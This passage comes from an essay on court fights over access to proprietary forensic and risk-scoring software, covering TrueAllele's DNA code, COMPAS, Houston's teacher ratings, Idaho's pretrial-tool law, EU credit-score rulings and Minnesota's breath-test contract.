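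The Appellate Division refused to reconsider its disclosure order on 2 March 2021, but two days later the state's Supreme Court put the order on hold while it decided whether to hear an appeal. The Attorney General wanted the decision read narrowly. In its first month, state prosecutors had received two requests that cited it to demand source code in matters unrelated to DNA. Lemieux still quoted the opinion's description of DNA software in 2025. But the Appellate Division had written its ruling for Frye hearings, and New Jersey dropped the Frye test in criminal cases in 2023. When a federal appeals court discussed defence access to TrueAllele's code in 2026, the only inspection it mentioned came from a different case.

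### The terms of inspection

Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert look at the code. The two sides spent months arguing over the conditions.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | One expert with no commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product | Experts with no commercial or employment interest in a competing product, and others who agree to the order |
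| Setting | A time and place the company chooses, with a company representative and video recording throughout | A stand-alone computer that the company provides |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Inspection notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Tools | No phones, tablets or storage devices, and no means of running the code | Any necessary software |
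| Court papers | Not specified | Filed under seal |
| Breach | Automatic $1,000,000 penalty, plus any other legal and financial consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

Cybergenetics later dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes, and prosecutors offered to host the inspection at their own office. The company kept the $1,000,000 penalty, which covered careless handling as well as deliberate leaks. The defence would also have had to accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts and buy $3,000,000 of liability insurance.

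A large fixed penalty can make sense, because a company can seldom prove who leaked a secret and so has a reason to demand more than its likely loss from anyone it does catch. Polinsky and Shavell apply the same logic to wrongdoers who often escape. But here the penalty applied to honest mistakes by someone working for a fee, and Adams did not think any expert would sign. The Appellate Division found no case with terms as rigid as Cybergenetics's, and compared them with a model order that the federal court in northern California uses in patent disputes. That order has no financial penalty and lets experts print portions of the code, although the companies in those disputes are often direct competitors. The Attorney General observed, however, that STRmix's confidentiality agreement contains similar restrictions.

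Perlin also argued that asking for the code was unreasonable because reading it would take too long. He said the program had about 170,000 lines of MATLAB, a mathematical programming language, and estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour. At that rate, reading it all would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. The judges concluded from the same estimate that a supervised visit with pen and paper could never be enough.

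Adams and Matthews estimated an effective reading speed of about 200 lines an hour, which would cut the job to 850 hours, or roughly five months. They also said that nobody reviews a large program by reading it from start to finish. Reviewers use tools that flag suspicious passages, and they run the program one step at a time to watch how its calculations change. They asked for an ordinary computer with a keyboard and mouse, a copy of the code that they could turn into a working program, and permission to install analysis tools.

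An AI system could now search the 170,000 lines for likely faults far faster than Adams could. Proving that TrueAllele carries out its statistical model correctly would be harder, because someone would first have to write down exactly what the model requires. Cybergenetics' terms would have ruled out using AI for either task. The defence's draft allowed necessary software on a stand-alone computer, which could have included an AI model that runs offline. Sending the code to a commercial AI service would need a judge's explicit permission, and Cybergenetics would have good grounds to object.

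### Ellis: a judge orders disclosure and the case ends

Federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged Lafon Ellis over a handgun left in a car. Cybergenetics reported that the DNA on the gun probably came from four people, and that a match with Ellis was 21.4 trillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated African American person. Ellis said the gun was not his.

His lawyers subpoenaed the code. In a declaration, Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) called the program a black box. They estimated six flaws for every 1,000 lines of code, which implies about 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU of Pennsylvania (2020) argued that the constitutional rights to due process and to confront witnesses required disclosure.

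On 26 February 2021, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis*, Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. Her three-page order relied on *Pickett*, decided three weeks earlier, and on the Supreme Court's rules for subpoenas before trial, which require the material to be relevant, admissible and specific. She noted that the DNA evidence was central to the case. The defence won access to an electronic copy that it could run and test. Graham, Attaran and Matthews (2022) report in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* that the protective order covered substantially more than source code.

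Ellis then pleaded guilty, so no court heard what the experts had found. One of them later testified for another defendant, Hunter Anderson, and named no specific fault in TrueAllele.

The expert may have stayed silent because he got less access to the code than he wanted, or because the protective order in *Ellis* restricted what he could reveal. But Anderson's lawyers never asked the *Ellis* court to relax the order, and they would have had every reason to ask if he had seen a fault that could distort a likelihood ratio. He most likely saw no such fault, which is mildly reassuring about the program, though much less so than a completed review would be.

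### Anderson: reliability without the code

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Anderson's identification. He was on parole, and federal law barred him from having a gun. The state laboratory could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his, but Cybergenetics calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. In *United States v. Anderson*, Brann (2023) ruled the evidence admissible after a two-day hearing with Perlin for the prosecution and two experts for the defence. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal that ruling.

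On 26 March 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld it. Bove (2026) reasoned in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that the question under *Daubert* was whether someone could test TrueAllele objectively, and that this did not depend on the source code. The government had given the defence the program's algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA profiles in the case, about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory, and a log of changes and bug fixes. Cybergenetics says in *US v. Anderson* (2024) that the defence refused to test the software.

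Bove disagreed with the *Pickett* court on nearly every point where it had favoured disclosure. He looked for acceptance among forensic DNA specialists and saw no need to ask computer scientists. He dismissed the estimate of six flaws per 1,000 lines of code because nobody had connected it to TrueAllele. He wrote that a *Daubert* hearing "is not a criminal discovery device" and refused to authorise "a fishing expedition" through the code.

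The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. It settles what prosecutors must show before a judge admits the evidence, but it does not bar judges from ordering disclosure on other grounds. Bove noted that his court had not had a chance to review the order in *Ellis*. McConnell (2026), a lawyer who writes about expert evidence in drug and medical device litigation, thought the opinion mostly sound but had reservations about the refusal to disclose the source code.

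### How much testing can show

Whether *Anderson* was right depends largely on what a defendant can learn by running a program whose code he cannot read, and he can learn more than the judges in *Pickett* recognized. A likelihood ratio has no true value, but a large set of ratios must follow a simple rule.

In the earlier example, 2% of people have the genotype, and a weight of 0.4 gave a ratio of 20. The average ratio over the whole population is the sum of each genotype's ratio times the share of people who have it. This genotype contributes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which is its weight. The weights of all the genotypes add up to 1, so the average ratio is 1. Therefore, no more than one unrelated person in 1,000 can have a ratio of 1,000 or higher, and no more than one in a million can have a ratio of a million.

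Anderson's lawyers could have compared the sample from the gun with all 27,000 profiles. If the program was working properly, they should have seen at most about 27 ratios above 1,000. If they had seen 200, they would have known that either the statistical model or the code was wrong, without having to read the code. The test detects faults that make the ratios too high for many people, but it could miss a fault that appears only with an unusual combination of genotypes. It also cannot check a ratio as high as 11.5 trillion, since nobody has trillions of profiles. Perlin's estimate that the chance of a false match in the case was one in 146 trillion must therefore come from a calculation that assumes the program works as he describes.

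Cybergenetics also ran the data through five programs written by other companies or laboratories and got similar ratios. This is the strongest evidence on either side in Anderson's own case, because if a fault in TrueAllele had produced its ratio, the other five programs would need faults with a similar effect. However, the company chose and ran the comparisons itself. Such programs sometimes disagree widely on difficult mixtures, so their agreement here supports this result more than it supports TrueAllele in general.

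The validation studies are harder to weigh. In *Pickett* the state had 36, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written or co-written six of those seven and advised on the other. In *Anderson*, which Brann decided about two years later, the government had 42, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven. The one peer-reviewed study added between the two counts was apparently his as well. Bove thought Perlin's role mattered little, because anonymous scientists had reviewed the papers. But reviewers usually judge what a paper reports without rerunning the program, and none of these reviewers had its code.

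One of the eight, which Perlin wrote with Virginia's forensic laboratory in 2014, reported a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Perlin estimated that human analysts make mistakes in 2% to 6% of comparisons. The study used samples from real cases, where nobody knows for certain who left the DNA. Researchers can still count false positives by comparing a sample with people who almost certainly had nothing to do with the crime, but it is harder to learn how often the program misses someone who did leave DNA. The 0.005% figure cannot be compared directly with the higher ones for STRmix because the studies used different mixtures.

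Defendants have two further objections that the studies do not answer. Upturn pointed out in *Pickett* that the version of TrueAllele in that case was newer than every validation study the state cited, and changes to code can introduce faults that no earlier study could have caught. Heimdahl and Matthews added that a program can be right on every sample in a study and wrong on a slightly different one, whereas a bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will also hold a five-tonne one.

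A change log helps with the problem of versions, though the two sides read such logs very differently. Cybergenetics disclosed a 46-page log for one component of TrueAllele in a Nebraska case, and Adams found the word "bug" in it 101 times. He acknowledged that not all of the bugs seemed serious, but complained that the log did not explain how the company had found or fixed them. Bove counted the log in *Anderson* among the disclosures that made the source code unnecessary. A log that gave each bug's effect on reported ratios, as STRmix's developers do for faults in their software, would be more useful than either side's inferences from the existing logs.

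On this evidence the Third Circuit was probably right to admit Anderson's result. The defence had a working program, a large set of test profiles and six similar answers, and it offered no sign of an error. Code review would matter more for a defendant whose ratio is in the hundreds, or whose mixture gets conflicting results from the programs. It would also matter if, as with FST, the seller had changed the program without describing the change in its published method.

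### Wexler's case against the privilege

The central question in *Anderson* was reliability, while in *Chubbs* it was whether a company may use trade secrecy to keep relevant evidence from a defendant at all. Rebecca Wexler's 2018 article is the fullest argument that companies may not.

Wexler maintains that the privilege has little history in criminal cases. It developed in civil litigation, where the opposing party may well be a business rival. A murder defendant is not going to sell a competing DNA program, and if his expert might pass the code to someone who would, a judge can forbid it with a protective order and punish a breach. The privilege also gives companies more protection than trade secret law does elsewhere, since even rivals in a trade secret lawsuit have to show each other confidential material. The privilege for conversations with a lawyer exists because clients would otherwise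 stay silent, but companies had commercial reasons to write forensic software before any court offered to shield it from defendants.

Sellers reply first that protective orders may fail to keep code secret. Perlin told the court in *Pickett* that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and that competitors would pay for his code. Cybergenetics warned in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) that releasing it could wreck a business. The history of FST partly supports this concern. A federal judge first restricted access to that program's code, then lifted the restrictions, and the news organisation ProPublica published it online. The public benefited, and the New York laboratory had no sales to lose, but a company might have lost a great deal. Still, this was not a leak, since the judge lifted the restrictions openly and could have refused to do so.

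Another reply is that the privilege already gives way to need. New Jersey's statute withholds it where secrecy would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", and even *Chubbs* left room for a defendant who could show that he needed the code. The dispute is then about how much a defendant must show. The California judges wanted a reason specific to the code, which the defendant had not seen. The New Jersey judges accepted an expert's explanation of what he would look for, together with evidence of faults in other programs. New Jersey's approach is more sensible, because it asks for something a defendant can provide.

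Abolishing the privilege would also achieve less than its critics hope. A defendant would still need a subpoena, and a judge who agreed with Bove might decide that the code was not relevant enough to justify one.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would deal with both problems. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced it in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2024. It would abolish the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases and give the defence both the source code and a working copy of the version used. It would also have NIST set standards for forensic software and run a testing programme. None of the three versions reached a vote, and the 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress has not enacted the measure since. Even if it passed, its ban on the privilege would not bind state courts, which heard the cases against Chubbs, Wakefield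 and Pickett.

### What changed for Cybergenetics

The litigation has taken up the company's time and required it to hire lawyers. In Virginia, a Fairfax County judge ordered Cybergenetics to provide the code in the prosecution of Clark Watson, and the company hired counsel to ask for a reconsideration and a different protective order. Defence teams can also get more from the company than the early defendants did. Cybergenetics lets either side run the program, and in *Anderson* the defence also received the test profiles and the log.

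None of this seems to have hurt the business. In these cases no court found a fault in TrueAllele or made the company pay for one. The 2021 count was 850 cases, and in a later declaration Cybergenetics put the total above 1,000, with testimony in more than 100 trials and results reported in 45 states. Perlin told the court in *Anderson* that judges had admitted the program's results in 37 cases, and the Third Circuit counted this as evidence of general acceptance. Its decision now binds federal trial judges in three states, so a prosecutor there who sends a sample to Cybergenetics can expect a shorter argument about admissibility.

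The inspection in *Ellis* has become a point in the company's favour. *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a sympathetic account of *Anderson* in Forensic Magazine, says Cybergenetics supplies trial lawyers with hundreds of exhibits for admissibility hearings, of which there have been more than 50. It also says Anderson's own lawyers had acknowledged the company's transparency in letting defence experts review its source code, though Cybergenetics had told the judge in *Ellis* that it was not willing to disclose the code.

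## Risk scores: COMPAS, Houston's teacher ratings and European credit scores

Corey Pickett could make prosecutors defend TrueAllele at a hearing before they presented its results to a jury. Someone facing a sentence, a parole decision or dismissal from a teaching job usually can't do this. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, for example, so a judge there can read a risk score that would fail the Daubert test. Risk scores are also harder to check than DNA results, because nobody knows in advance which prisoner will offend again.

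### What COMPAS takes in and gives back

Northpointe, an American company that now trades as equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to prisons, probation departments and parole authorities. It is ordinary statistical software built around a regression model, a formula that gives each input a weight. The company fitted the model to the records of past offenders.

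Staff fill in the inputs from the person's criminal file and an interview. The questionnaire in Broward County, Florida, had 137 questions. Most are used for a separate assessment of needs such as housing and drug treatment, and the company has said that its risk model uses only six inputs. The report on Eric Loomis, whose case went to Wisconsin's highest court, listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

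The program combines the weighted inputs into a raw score and compares it with the raw scores of a norm group, a large set of earlier offenders. It reports a number from 1 to 10 for each of three risks: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a violent offence. Each number represents a tenth of the norm group, so an 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than about 70% of the group's, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The same raw score could be a 6 against one norm group and an 8 against another.

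The judge and the defendant see the same report, which shows the answers and a chart of three bars. Neither sees the weights or the data on the norm group. The agency that pays for the program usually doesn't see them either.

### Eric Loomis's appeal

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The corrections department's background report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS results, which were high on all three risk measures. The report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation and imposed consecutive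 sentences of eleven years in total, six of them in custody.

Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process because he could not check their accuracy, as Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. He also said that the judge had sentenced him as a member of a group rather than as an individual, and that the formula took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

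On accuracy, Loomis relied on a case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. The justices thought his case was different because he had the same report as the judge, could check the 21 answers, and could argue that the scores were wrong. Such checks can catch a clerk's error, such as typing 12 arrests instead of 2, but not a formula that gives arrests too much weight.

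The justices looked at outside studies of COMPAS, which had mixed results. New York officials had judged it satisfactory for people on probation. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among state prisoners, but a 2010 study gave its general risk scale 0.70, the conventional pass mark, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The violence scale scored below 0.70. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 but had not finished its own study. The justices added that they were in no position to judge the science.

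The justices accepted that the scores describe groups. According to the corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never been violent. But the justices reasoned that a judge who weighs the score alongside other facts about the defendant is still sentencing an individual. The department expects its staff to disagree with the program in about 10% of cases.

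Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the court never settled the question. Loomis contended that the program counted being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. These methods have opposite effects on a man's score. Men reoffend more often, so counting sex as a risk factor raises his score, but comparing him only with other men lowers it, because more of them have high raw scores. The justices held that using sex made the scores more accurate, which is plausible if sex is one of the inputs. But with separate norm groups, an 8 for a woman would probably mean a lower risk than an 8 for a man, and a judge who read them as equal would be misled.

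The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices found that he had given it little or no weight. All seven agreed on the result. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### What a warning changes for the seller

The justices did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS must carry a written notice making these points:

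- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
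- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) pointed out that the tool's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, was content with the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling and announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use the tool to help judges.

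Northpointe might keep the state's business even if the warning made judges lose faith in the scores, because the corrections department chose COMPAS and also uses it for supervision and treatment, which Loomis did not challenge. A judge who reads the notice learns that there are doubts about the scores but not how often they are wrong, so he cannot tell whether to discount an 8 slightly or ignore it. An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review in 2017 made a similar criticism. The notice would also be much the same for a careful product as for a careless one, so it gives Northpointe little reason to improve its formula. The exception is the warning about the missing Wisconsin study, which the justices said could be removed once the study was done, though they did not say who should pay for it.

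Requiring judges to give independent reasons protects defendants, but it also makes errors in the scores less likely to come to light. If a sentence has to be justified without the score, a wrong score will rarely be grounds for overturning it. A defendant who proved that his score of 8 should have been a 3 could expect to be told, as Loomis was, that his sentence would have been the same. He therefore has little reason to pay an expert to look for the error. The warnings do almost nothing to make errors more likely to be found or more costly to the seller.

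Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, objected more narrowly that the justices had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, even though they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required each sentencing judge to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would have given appeal judges something to review and might eventually have shown a pattern of errors.

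### Working out the formula from its results

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to learn, without the company's help, how COMPAS works. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), they used records of several thousand people from Broward County, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained and published. The records included raw scores, ages and criminal histories, but not most of the questionnaire answers.

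Their method relied on people with little or no criminal record. If the formula starts from a person's age and adds something for each kind of past offence, the lowest score at any age should belong to people with no offences. Plotting the lowest scores against age therefore shows the part of the formula that depends on age. Northpointe had said that each year of age lowers the score in its violence formula by a fixed amount, which would produce a straight line, but the researchers found a curve.

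They then subtracted the age part and tried to explain the remainder from people's criminal records, but could do so only roughly. Some people with long records had surprisingly low scores, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from a wrong answer on the questionnaire, an input missing from their data or the formula itself. They also argued that ProPublica's 2016 finding of racial bias, which began a long dispute over how to define fairness, rested partly on a mistaken assumption about how COMPAS uses age. If they were right, secrecy had hurt Northpointe too, because the company could not easily rebut a wrong guess without publishing the formula. Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in the same journal that critics had misunderstood what COMPAS is.

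Rudin and other colleagues had also shown that three simple rules predicted new arrests in the Broward data about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited another study, in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS.

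These results weaken the usual argument for secrecy, because a rival gains little by copying a formula if three rules that anyone can read work as well. Northpointe may have more to fear from its customers, who might question the price, although they also get the needs assessment and case-management software, which three rules cannot replace.

### New York: one expert, on paper

In 2016 New York's parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez after COMPAS rated him a high risk. Wexler, the critic of the trade secret privilege, described his case the following year. Rodríguez discovered that an official had wrongly answered a question about his disciplinary record. He could point to the mistake, but he could not show how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. The Wisconsin justices had relied on the chance to check one's answers, but in his case that was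 not enough.

New York's parole board uses COMPAS more formally than Wisconsin's judges do. A state regulation requires it to consider the scores, and if it refuses release despite a favourable score, it must name the scale and explain why. In March 2018, people serving possible life sentences for crimes committed before they turned 18 sued the board's commissioners. They argued that the constitution entitled them to a realistic chance of release once they had matured. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 26, had been convicted at 13 and had received a high score for violence. A formula that counts age at first arrest would raise his risk score however much he changed, but the prisoners could not show how much weight COMPAS gave to youth. Northpointe had confirmed only that age was one of the inputs.

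In February 2021 Judith McCarthy, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Northpointe to hand over the data on its norm group and the regression models for its general and violent risk scales. Only eight named lawyers could see them. The lawyers could not interpret the material and wanted to show it to Rudin. Northpointe objected that giving her access would threaten the company's "very existence", and noted that Rudin had said publicly that someone should put it out of business.

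In September 2021, McCarthy overruled the objection in *Flores v. Stanford*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the protective orders, and her low opinion of COMPAS was not evidence that she would break them. A leak would also harm the company financially rather than endanger the public, and a court could usually remedy that harm with damages or an injunction. Northpointe had argued that its formula was barely relevant, since seven of the eight prisoners named in the suit had received favourable scores and the board had refused them anyway. McCarthy answered that the weight COMPAS gives to youth mattered to the prisoners' constitutional claims whatever their own scores were.

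Rudin had offered to keep the files on a password-protected computer, but the conditions required her to work from paper copies. She could not copy, scan or "manipulate" the material, or use it in any other project. A formula is short enough to read on paper, so she could learn how it treats a 13-year-old's first arrest. But checking whether the norm group contains enough people like Delima, or whether the company fitted its formula correctly, means running calculations on the records, which is hard to do from a printout.

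No finding from the inspection has become public, and the conditions make that unlikely to change unless the case goes to trial. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the judge told both sides in February 2023 to discuss a settlement, and they went into mediation. In 2025 the state's corrections department proposed a rule requiring the board to give "great weight" to immaturity and other features of youth, and said the rule would help settle the suit. WRVO's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier for juvenile* (2025) describes a change in how commissioners should judge young offenders but none in the software. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in June 2026.

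The prisoners won more access than Loomis did, and more than most defendants who asked for TrueAllele's code, probably because theirs was a civil suit, in which judges routinely order companies to disclose secrets to the other side's experts. The order raised the chance that someone would find a fault in Northpointe's system, but it also kept other customers from hearing about it.

### Houston: the agency gives up the score

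Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS Institute. EVAAS estimates how much "value" a teacher adds by comparing students' test scores with what their earlier results would predict. Between 2011 and 2016 these ratings made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations, and the district could dismiss teachers based on them (Education Week, 2017). Soon after adopting the system, the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. SAS refused to share its algorithm with the teachers or the district.

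The teachers' union sued in 2014. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed its procedural due process claim to go to trial (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*). He rejected the argument that the ratings were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. But Texas public school teachers with contracts cannot lose their jobs without due process, which includes a chance to show that the evidence against them is wrong. Nobody outside SAS could recalculate a rating, and the district did not audit the ratings. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single rating without paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change their colleagues' ratings too.

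Smith did not order SAS to disclose its program. He reasoned that if an agency's policy depends on secret calculations that deny people due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and let the company keep its secret. In *Loomis*, the court left both the secret and the policy in place. The rulings differ largely because a Houston teacher could lose her job mainly because of a rating, while Loomis's judge had said that the scores made no difference.

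In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said that this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the judge's standard. This is the winning side's account, but it rightly focuses on the contractor, because an agency that cannot use a secret score has a reason to look for a seller that will explain its calculations. This is close to what Hay and Spier expect when the user of a product has to bear the harm it does.

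The lawsuit put less pressure on SAS than the settlement suggests. Houston's school board had already let its EVAAS contract lapse in 2016 after a tied vote, so SAS had lost Houston as a customer before the settlement. The case also settled before any appeal, so the ruling set no binding precedent for other courts. SAS kept selling EVAAS to other states without publishing the program.

### Idaho: no trade secrets in bail decisions

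*Idaho Code § 19-1910* requires that everything the builder of a pretrial risk tool used to build or validate it be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. A defendant can review all the calculations and data behind his own score. No builder or user of a tool may invoke trade secrecy to keep this material out of a lawsuit or prosecution. The law took effect on 1 July 2019. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for such laws, called it the first of its kind in any state in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

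The bill's sponsor wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the original version would have required builders to prove their tools free of bias against protected groups before anyone used them. The law as passed opens tools to testing but does not require it. It also covers only decisions made before trial, such as bail, so it would not have helped a man in Loomis's position.

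Idaho's rule removes most of the obstacles that the prisoners in *Flores* faced. A defendant needs no protective order, and a professor who finds a fault in one case can publish it and warn defendants in all the others. A company that wants to keep its secret must give up its sales in Idaho, which is a small market. Leaving would cost the company much more if a large state passed the same law.

Courts may not need companies to supply risk scores. The Idaho Supreme Court ordered in *In re Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024) that from January 2025 the state's courts may consider only approved pretrial tools. It found that two had been proven nationally: Virginia's pretrial assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, which a philanthropic foundation paid for. Both have published scoring rules that a clerk could apply by hand. The court's stated reason was validation, not openness,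 so the statute may not be why it chose them. But the order shows that a state can meet Idaho's standard and still use risk scores.

### Europe: a right against the company that makes the score

Loomis, the New York prisoners and the Houston teachers all had to challenge a public agency to get at a private company's formula. European law lets people go directly to the company. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights against whoever controls the processing of their data, which includes a company that calculates scores from its own files. The two leading judgments concern credit scores bought by private firms.

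SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. One lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

This argument could have defeated the applicant's claim. Article 22 of the regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and people subject to such decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe no such explanation, and the lender would owe one but could not give it because it did not have the formula. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union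 held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the buyer "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case reported that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

The judgment left open how much a company must explain. In Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian authorities ordered the agency to explain, and it pleaded trade secrecy. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of which of her data the agency had used and how. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have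 changed the result, but not by handing over a complex formula, which few people could understand.

Under this judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out national laws that refuse access as a general rule whenever a business secret is at stake. The customer could learn less than the New York prisoners, whose own expert read the formula, but she did not need an expert, a lawsuit against the phone company or a theory about what was wrong with the score.

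A right against the seller also makes the seller responsible for complying. When Houston lost, the district had to change its policy, but SAS did not have to do anything. A credit agency that ignores a valid request risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can sue it for compensation. Because it faces this risk with every person it scores, a formula that is easy to explain saves it money. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that people could calculate themselves from twelve published criteria. The judgments gave the company a practical reason for the change, though they may not have been the main one, since it had faced public criticism for years.

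However, a customer who learns that a longer history at one address would have raised her score still does not know whether the formula predicts who pays. The right to an explanation also depends on how heavily the buyer relies on the score, which the buyer knows better than anyone. A lender that has an employee look briefly at each file can argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, much as Loomis's judge said that COMPAS had made no difference. The regulation would not have covered Loomis's case. It covers public agencies that decide on benefits, but a separate directive governs the use of personal data to prosecute and punish crime, and that directive does not include the right to an explanation of the logic.

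## Breath-test machines: Minnesota's contract gave the state the code

Idaho needed a statute to open risk tools to defendants, but in Minnesota, drivers accused of drunk driving got access to a breath-test machine's code through two terms in a purchase contract. The contract made it harder for the state to tell a judge that only the seller had the source code.

Minnesota invited bids for new machines in 1996 and chose the Intoxilyzer 5000EN from CMI, a Kentucky company, which later sold about 267 of them in the state. The machine passes infrared light through a driver's breath and calculates the alcohol concentration from how much light the breath absorbs. Its program is ordinary code, about 50,000 lines stored on two chips, and changes only when a technician installs a new version.

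Minnesota police used the machine in about 24,000 cases in 2007, according to MPR News' *Breathalyzer maker agrees to give state access to code* (2009). A driver could lose his licence in a civil case because of a high reading, which could also support a criminal charge. State law let prosecutors present readings without calling an expert, so in an ordinary case nobody had to show that the machine worked.

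### Two clauses and an order to produce the code

The ownership clause gave the state "all copyrightable material" that CMI created and that "arises out of the performance of this Contract". The other clause required CMI to give information to lawyers for people charged with crimes if a court ordered it. In its 2008 *Answer and Counterclaim for Declaratory Judgment*, CMI pointed out that the contract did not define "information". The company said it had enclosed with its bid a sample confidentiality agreement covering only the operator's manual, and that for ten years the state had neither objected nor claimed to own any code.

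In 2006 a driver named Dale Underdahl, who was contesting the loss of his licence, asked for the complete source code, and a district judge ordered the state to produce it. The state's Commissioner of Public Safety asked the higher courts to block the order. The state argued that it did not possess the code and did not own all of it, according to *Intoxilyzers*, a page on the former attorney general's website.

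The Minnesota Supreme Court refused to block the order in 2007. According to Casemine's *Access to Proprietary Source Code in DUI Cases*, the justices thought the ownership clause suggested that at least part of the code belonged to the state. They also noted that the state could use the information clause to get what it needed from CMI. *Minnesota Court Orders Release of Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2007), a post on a Columbia University computer science site, welcomed the decision but warned that the ruling might not help defendants elsewhere, because it depended on Minnesota's contract.

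Drivers' lawyers across the state then began routinely asking for the code. According to CMI, most district judges refused, but a minority ordered the state to produce it. Underdahl also faced criminal charges, as did another driver, Timothy Brunner, and the judges in both cases set a deadline. According to Justice Meyer, who wrote the Supreme Court's next opinion, the state had 30 days to produce the code or lose some of the charges and the use of the breath tests.

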